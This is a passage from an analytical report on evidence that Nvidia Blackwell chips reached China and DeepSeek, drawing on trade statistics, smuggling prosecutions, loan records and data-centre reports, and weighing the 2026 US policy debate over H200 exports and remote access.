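The paper itself gives an innocent explanation for much of this gap. Taiwan records where it sends goods, while China records where they were made. If a Taiwanese factory ships a server to Malaysia and a dealer there sends it to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The customs category also includes general-purpose servers, which don't need a license. The factor of 75 therefore shows that many servers reached China through other countries, but not that anyone smuggled them.

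The price evidence is stronger. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000. General-purpose servers cost far less. An eight-chip B200 system would normally cost about $280,000 to $330,000, judging by the black-market price and markup that DigiTimes reported. An average this high is difficult to explain unless many of the servers contained AI chips.

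The goods could still have been legal AI chips. The average price rose sharply in 2026, and BIS began to consider licenses for the H200 that January. If licensed H200 servers reached China through Malaysia, they would also have raised the average. Customs data are also only as accurate as the declarations behind them, and some people in this trade lie on the forms, so Nanos and colleagues overstate the reliability of the public figures when they call them "infallible".

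They put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 eight-chip servers, which would draw at most about 0.4 gigawatts. So even on a generous reading, the public statistics account for only about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on SemiAnalysis' private data and on routes for which it has published no numbers. One of these is reexport from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source.

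SemiAnalysis sells supply-chain data, including the model behind its charts, so a dramatic finding is good for its business. But its customers also pay for accuracy, and anyone with access to the trade statistics can check the price argument. National totals don't identify buyers, however. DeepSeek's cluster for V4-Pro would have drawn about 4 megawatts, less than 0.3% of SemiAnalysis' figure, which is too little to identify in these data.

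### What US prosecutors have alleged

Court files are more specific about chips, money and people. The table combines details from Epoch AI, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) and the news magazine The Wire China.

| Case | Chips | Value of the scheme | What reportedly reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | About half B200s, by Epoch AI's estimate | $2.5 billion | At least $510 million worth of servers |
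| Hao Global, Texas | About 7,000 H100s and H200s | $160 million | 1,776 H100s |
| Sham real-estate company, Florida | A100s, H100s and H200s | Not given | 400 A100s |
| English, Kelly and Zheng | Mainly A100s, H100s and A800s | $170 million for the first order | Nothing from the two known orders, which both failed |

Only the Supermicro case involves Blackwells. In March 2026, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and accused him of sending its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. According to Epoch AI, the indictment dates the first B200 diversions to April 2025, and $510 million worth of servers reached China that April and May. At Epoch AI's ratio of chips to dollars, those servers would hold about 16,000 chips.

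If the charges are true, thousands of Blackwells were entering China through Southeast Asia at least seven months before The Information reported that DeepSeek had some. The alleged method is similar too. Prosecutors say the sham company could not have stored or used the servers it bought, and that most of them went on to China through brokers.

The Texas case shows why investigators rarely trace chips to the final user. Alan Hao Hsu bought chips from Lenovo through his company, Hao Global, and told Lenovo that the users were in the United States or Thailand. He has pleaded guilty. Investigators say that workers in warehouses near New York covered Nvidia's labels with the made-up brand name "SANDKYAN", and that the boxes then left for Canada as "adapters".

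Hsu had two Chinese customers. One was a company in Shenzhen that is not named in court documents. The other was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company that The Wire China traced to a larger logistics company in Shenzhen. A logistics company is probably not training language models, so the chips were presumably for someone else, whose identity is not public.

Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like this were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that frontier developers need. His point is fair for the largest American companies, but DeepSeek seems to have trained V4-Pro on far fewer chips. The 7,000 Hopper chips in Hsu's scheme would have had slightly more computing power than the Blackwell cluster in DePue's best estimate. A single smuggling ring of this size could therefore have supplied DeepSeek if it had sold Blackwells and had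 not been caught.

Neither Gerut nor The Wire China connects any of the defendants to DeepSeek. This is weak evidence in DeepSeek's favor, because prosecutors can prove that someone sent chips to China without a license even if they don't know who used them. Cases are also slow, and a lawyer told Gerut that investigations now under way may not lead to charges for several years.

#### The routes in public records

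C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted Nvidia chips. In September it described three routes.

Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were hidden inside much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. Separately, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also traced the ownership of Megaspeed, a possible third route, through a network of companies and concluded that its real owners may have ties to China.

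The documented shipments are worth only about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that a document mentioned explicitly. Chips shipped in a box labeled "adapters" would not be counted. Its published summary doesn't mention DeepSeek, and the buyers it describes are universities and research institutes rather than AI companies.

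### A GB300 rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported the clearest public evidence so far that whole Blackwell racks have reached China, in a story that The Business Times (2026) carried as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The rack was in a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project, and the loan documents gave its serial number.

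Bloomberg's reporters entered the number into a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built the rack, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Gigabyte would not say who first bought the rack. How it got to China is unknown.

A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency. It also listed 32 servers with H200s.

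This is good evidence because it wasn't produced for journalists. The warranty database confirms only that the serial number belongs to a real rack, and the location comes from the borrower's paperwork, but a bank has good reason to check that its collateral exists. It is a little odd that the loan was so large, since a 72-chip rack would cost about $5 million at $70,000 per chip, the price DePue used. Shuoyao may have pledged other assets too, or the rack may be worth much more in China.

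The data center has links to Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed in 2023 and no longer works there. Nvidia investigated her relationship with Jensen Huang, and the allegation that she spied for Beijing remains unproven. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Nobody has established how the rack reached Shanghai, so its presence there is not evidence that she or Megaspeed moved it.

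The rack would be about two meters tall and weigh around 1.5 tonnes. It arrived even though Jensen Huang had argued that such systems were too big to smuggle.

Its arrival weakens the case that DeepSeek rented the GB200s or GB300s that match V4-Pro's weights. Kezhan's filing is especially relevant because it dates from late 2025, when DeepSeek was reportedly developing V4, while the GB300 rack appears only in documents from November 2026.

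Still, V4-Pro would have needed 28 to 35 racks, far more than one, and Shanghai is a long way from Inner Mongolia. Neither Stan nor The Business Times reports any connection between the two borrowers and DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek in Inner Mongolia

The US official said in February that the Blackwells were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia. In April 2026, DeepSeek advertised jobs in Ulanqab, a city in the region, for people to manage a data center from the start of construction to daily operation, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026).

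The advertisements surprised at least one analyst who follows DeepSeek. Xu (2026), in *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, wrote that he had assumed its data centers were mainly in Hangzhou, where it is headquartered, or Beijing. The official had named Inner Mongolia seven weeks earlier, which suggests that the US government knew something about DeepSeek's plans, though it could have known about a building project without knowing anything about Blackwells.

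In July, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story, reported that DeepSeek wanted to add one gigawatt of computing capacity in Ulanqab, about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing. It planned to build some of the capacity itself and lease the rest. Two people familiar with the plan said DeepSeek hoped to have part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028.

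In September, Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at the site, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The company intends to use them for inference and has no current plan to train models on them, even though Huawei designed the 950DT for training. Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order because it is short of components such as advanced memory.

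DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips but had so far relied on Nvidia's for training, according to the Ukrainian version of the same Bloomberg story by Сизов (2026), *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*. This agrees with the evidence from V4's weights, but the story doesn't identify the Nvidia chips as Blackwells or give their location.

#### One site or two

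The official cannot have been describing the building now under construction, because a cluster that trained V4 had to be running by early 2026 at the latest and that building will not open for at least another year. If the official was right, DeepSeek already had servers elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, perhaps in a finished part of the same campus or in space leased from another company.

Inner Mongolia had plenty of data-center space to lease. Forkast counts about 89 data centers in Ulanqab alone, with projects from companies including Alibaba, Huawei and Apple. In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a campus there with a planned capacity of two gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The official gave the location only as "Inner Mongolia", a region larger than France and Spain combined that has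 other data-center hubs, including one near Hohhot.

| Site | Status | Chips | Basis for the claim about chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's data center, as described in February 2026 | In use, if the official was right | Blackwell | One unnamed US official, who said "likely" |
| DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab | Under construction | At least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs | Unnamed people familiar with the plan |
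| VNET's campus in Ulanqab | Operating | Huawei Ascend 910C | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Huawei's campus near Hohhot | Operating | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Epoch AI's estimate |

#### Satellite images, permits and company records

No public satellite image, permit or company record appears to place Blackwell chips at a DeepSeek site in Inner Mongolia.

Satellite images are poorly suited to identifying chips because they can show the cooling units on a roof but not what is in the servers. Epoch AI uses them to study large data centers, including the two in the table. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the computers on that campus draw 221 megawatts, based on images and a model of the cooling equipment. Epoch AI thinks the chips there may belong to ByteDance. Its *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus near Hohhot at 170 megawatts. Epoch AI works out the type of chip from other information,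 such as which chips the owner could have obtained.

A Blackwell cluster for V4-Pro would also be easy to miss, because it would draw only about 2% as much power as VNET's campus. DeepSeek could have kept it in one room of a large data center without visibly changing the building's exterior.

An observer would also need to know where to look. Data Center Map's online directory entry, *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, lists the new site as planned and its exact location as not public. The location of the older site, if it exists, is not public either.

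Permits are similarly limited as evidence. A third-party list of projects approved by local authorities in Ulanqab includes more than ten companies that plan to build there. Such a list can show who is building, but it doesn't record which chips they have, and it may omit tenants who lease space.

Loan documents look more promising after Bloomberg's discovery in Shanghai. Companies that buy expensive servers often borrow against them, and lenders want serial numbers. DeepSeek may not have needed to borrow, but a company that leased servers to it might have. A filing that listed Blackwell servers in Ulanqab or Hohhot would support the official's claim about location, and a lease that named DeepSeek as the user would come close to proving it.

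## The dispute over chip policy after the allegation

When the official accused DeepSeek in February 2026, Washington was already arguing about sales of another Nvidia chip, the H200, to China. On 8 December 2025, President Trump had announced that "approved customers" there could buy the H200, the best chip of the older Hopper generation. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that the US government would take a 25% surcharge. DeepSeek was a possible customer, so the accusation bore on whether Washington should allow sales to it and similar companies.

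### H200 sales up to December 2026

The Commerce Department set the terms in a January rule, announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Chinese buyers had to show that they had adequate security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes. Nvidia had to certify that it had enough stock in the United States. US law does not let the government charge a fee on exports, so the chips also had to enter the United States, where importers paid a 25% tariff, before going on to China. This route made Beijing uneasy that the chips might be tampered with, according to *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Aaj News.

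On 10 February, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told a hearing that Nvidia "must live with" the terms for its AI chip sales to China. When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to keep to the restrictions, he deferred to Trump (BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Nearly three months after Trump's announcement, David Peters, the department's head of export enforcement, said it had not yet approved any H200 sales to China (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*).

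By mid-May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or roughly 750,000 in total, but none had received any. Aaj News relayed a source's account that the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Lutnick had given senators a similar explanation in April, saying that China's government wanted to keep investment in its own chip industry.

In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released license records for this period. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, with entries marked "Approved, not shipped". Peters' statement fits these records only if the earliest licenses were for chips other than the H200.

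Deliveries of the H200 began slowly. On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that Beijing was approving purchases case by case and wanted companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (reprinted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)).

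Nvidia then stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October, but had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales can't have covered the whole Hong Kong stockpile, because that would put the price at only $4,000 a chip.

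### Whether DeepSeek could buy H200s

DeepSeek needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. China gave its permission first, with conditions that officials were still working out, according to two people cited by Reuters on 30 January (Aaj News' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* (2026)). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had received permission for more than 400,000 chips in total. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he had not heard of the approvals and thought China was still finalizing the license.

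In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told several companies, including DeepSeek, that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. They seem to have given DeepSeek conditional approval twice, in January and again in July.

No public report says that Washington approved DeepSeek. The press has named Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com among the ten or so cleared buyers, which leaves about six unnamed. DeepSeek could be one of them, but it would be a strange choice. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. BIS would probably refuse licenses for a listed company, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. The administration held off on the listing,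 so a sale remained legally possible, but the government would have had to license chips for a company its own panel wanted to blacklist.

No report describes a delivery of licensed H200s to DeepSeek. The company could not have trained the V4 preview on them anyway, because the preview came out in April, before the first reported deliveries.

### McGuire's argument about trust

Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told Reuters on the day the accusation appeared that China's leading AI companies were "brazenly violating" the export controls. For that reason, he said, "we obviously cannot expect that they will comply with U.S. conditions" against helping the Chinese military.

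McGuire assumed that DeepSeek had broken the rules, which nobody has proved. If DeepSeek rented its Blackwells abroad, it found a legal way around the controls, and a company that careful about the law might also follow the terms of a license. He also generalized from DeepSeek to China's leading companies, but Alibaba and Tencent are far larger, do business around the world and have more to lose from US penalties.

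Supporters of the sales can also argue that a license gives Washington leverage, because a company that expects to buy another 50,000 chips next year has a reason to follow the rules and keep its license. Washington has no such leverage over a company that buys from smugglers. At a January hearing, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended the rule's conditions, pointing out that they excluded military end users and included controls on remote access, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026).

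But leverage works only if Washington can find out when a buyer breaks the terms, and McGuire's argument is strong on this point. American inspectors can't enter a Chinese data center without Beijing's consent. Nvidia's system for verifying a chip's identity does not work on Hopper chips, which include the H200. BIS can screen a buyer before the sale but has few ways to check what the buyer does afterward. These limits would exist even if DeepSeek had never used a Blackwell, so the accusation adds less to McGuire's case than he suggested.

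In May, McGuire argued separately that every chip Nvidia sells to China is one fewer for American companies. The requirement that Nvidia certify its US stock partly addressed this concern. If supply was as tight as he thought, the stockpile in Hong Kong was bad for everyone, because Nvidia had used scarce parts on 600,000 chips that neither country was running.

### Khan's argument about the shortage

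Saif Khan, another former Biden official, told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese-made chips, and that H200 approvals would therefore be "a lifeline".

Smuggling alone is weak evidence of a chip shortage in China. A company might pay extra for Blackwells because they are faster or because its engineers already know Nvidia's software, even if it could get plenty of Huawei chips. DeepSeek's reported cluster of a few thousand chips doesn't show that the whole country is short of AI chips.

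Khan was probably right about the shortage, and better evidence for it has appeared since. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. In November, Benjamin Ho of Maybank told the Straits Times that SMIC, China's top chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers like DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*).

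His conclusion also depends on whether H200s would add to China's chip supply or replace Huawei chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), argues that they would add to it, because China can't make enough chips to meet demand and its companies would buy H200s as well as every available Huawei chip. IFP expected Chinese output in 2026 to be 1–2% of US production.

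Beijing let in some tens of thousands of H200s but left hundreds of thousands in Hong Kong, which complicates Khan's argument that the chips were a lifeline. Chinese companies could still have had a use for the rest, since officials apparently cared more about building up the domestic industry than about relieving the companies' shortage quickly.

### Sacks and Huang on Huawei

Sacks and Huang argued that chip sales to China would keep Chinese developers on American technology and give Huawei less reason to catch up. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

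This is plausible because every company that buys Huawei chips helps fund Huawei's research and has to adapt its own software to them, which makes it easier to buy Huawei again. If Nvidia's chips were available, many companies would skip that effort. Chinese companies clearly want Nvidia hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, which the rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

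IFP's best reply is that Beijing can guarantee Huawei's sales through procurement mandates and import restrictions. Beijing had already banned Nvidia's weaker H20. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, competition from the H200 does not reduce its sales.

Events in 2026 mostly supported that reply. The sales could slow Huawei only if Beijing let companies buy H200s in large numbers, and it didn't. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. An analyst at Hutong Research put the share at 55% for 2025, so Huang was presumably describing a more recent period or counting differently.

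In September, Huawei announced that it was bringing its next AI chip forward by nine months, to early 2027, according to The Straits Times. Huang could cite this as proof that the controls spur Huawei on. But the announcement came after Washington had agreed to H200 sales, so his opponents could argue that sales don't slow Huawei down.

Some White House officials had assumed instead that Huawei was already nearly level with Nvidia, so selling H200s would give little away. According to a press report quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The committee questioned these assessments in a letter to Lutnick four days after Trump's announcement. CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips and the NVL72 has 72, so Huawei needed over five times as many chips to match Nvidia, which is a serious drawback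 because it can't make enough of them.

### Whether smuggling shows that the controls fail

If DeepSeek could get Blackwells despite the ban, one might conclude that the ban costs Nvidia money without stopping anyone. Opponents of the controls can also cite Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power.

Defenders of the controls usually reply that the controls are affecting a company that can buy only a few thousand chips, and at inflated prices. Prices are a good test, because a ban that nobody had to respect would not raise them. In its 2025 investigation of the black market, the Financial Times found eight-chip Blackwell servers selling in China for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan. AsiaOne reports that dealers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server by the end of October 2026. The newer figure may be for a better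 model, and a worldwide shortage could explain part of the rise, but a sixfold increase would be unlikely if the ban had no effect.

Many restricted chips still reach China despite the export controls, but the controls do make chips scarce there. Whether they are worth keeping depends on how much more computing power China would have without them.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

In its analysis of the H200, IFP estimated how much more of the AI computing power produced in 2026 would go to the United States than to China. The estimate depends partly on whether American companies make good use of Blackwell's FP4 arithmetic.

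| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage without FP4 | US advantage with FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| No chip exports to China and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 exports | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

(The report is not quite consistent. Its summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure, and one sentence in the body attaches the 1.3-to-4.0 range to the case with FP4. The table follows IFP's own reasoning that FP4 helps the United States.)

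The ranges in the bottom row come from different assumptions about Chinese demand and whether making H200s takes factory capacity away from Blackwells. IFP assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have on a weakened Blackwell, and that the money would buy 70% as much computing power. It also assumed up to $15 billion in Chinese government subsidies.

IFP's comparison leaves smuggling out of the top row but includes some smuggled Blackwells in the export scenarios, so H200 sales caused only part of the drop from 21 to 4. If Epoch AI is roughly right about smuggling, the real advantage without exports was already well below 21.

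Exports were also far from unlimited. The full allowance was about 750,000 chips, and only a small part of it reached the mainland. IFP's figures are a better guide to the policy's largest possible effect than to what happened in 2026.

A limited sale could still matter a great deal to a single developer. DePue's best estimate for V4-Pro's cluster is equal to about 5,000 to 6,300 H100s, and the H200 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received are more powerful than that cluster, and a full allowance of 75,000 would be at least 12 times as powerful as the cluster. This supports the argument in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, that small sales also carry a serious risk.

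IFP also estimated that a Chinese company could match an American Blackwell training cluster with H200s for about 50% more. If that is right, banning Blackwells while selling plenty of H200s would make training more expensive for DeepSeek but would not prevent it.

### Early effects of the November rule

The remote-access rule of November 2026 affected a much larger supply than the H200 sales had. Data centers abroad provide roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to the Hutong Research analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had expected this supply to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

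By 12 November, Chinese companies expected restrictions and were rushing to secure capacity (The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026)). After BIS announced the rule on 16 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that less computing power could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he told investors. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data center target. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance.

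These are mostly warnings and paused deals. Existing operators have until February to get a license, so few Chinese developers are likely to have lost chips they were already using. Executives also have some reason to blame a new rule for delays that might have happened anyway.

Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best, because they invested early in their own data centers, and thinks Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed. DeepSeek is somewhere between these two groups. It owns some Nvidia chips, but its planned data center in Inner Mongolia is at least a year from opening. If it did rent the Blackwells used to start V4's training, it will now find it much harder to rent a larger cluster for the next model.

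Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) think the restrictions will slow Chinese developers in the short term but give Beijing another reason to speed up work on its own chips. The slowdown is easier to believe, because Chinese chipmakers already had strong incentives before November. Huawei had brought its next chip forward in September, and a year ago IFP cited a forecast that SMIC would nearly triple its output for Huawei during 2026. SMIC's factories are almost full, so more urgency will not produce many more chips in 2027. It might over several years, if companies that used to rent Nvidia chips abroad spend that money on Huawei's and adapt their software to them. Poe Zhao, who runs the publication Hello China Tech, told AFP that training on Chinese chips still usually takes more time and engineering.

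### Links between the allegation and policy decisions

No public evidence shows that the accusation against DeepSeek changed a US decision about chips. The official who made the accusation would not say how it would affect DeepSeek's chances of buying H200s. Washington cleared about ten other Chinese companies to buy H200s within three months, so the accusation did not stop H200 sales in general. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

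The November rule would make as much sense as a response to Moonshot's servers in Thailand or ByteDance's plans in Malaysia as it would to a company that had trained its model on rented Blackwells. BIS called the rule a "logical extension" of the existing license requirement for companies based in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). DePue published his study of V4's weights only four days before the announcement, which is very little time to write a rule of that length. Several outlets instead linked the rule to the scandal over Huang, though they too relied mainly on the timing.

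On 28 January, before the official made the allegation, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to Lutnick with concerns about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek. The committee cited the Blackwell allegation in its April report, which is the clearest documented use of it in policymaking, but made its Entity List recommendation in the chapter on distillation.
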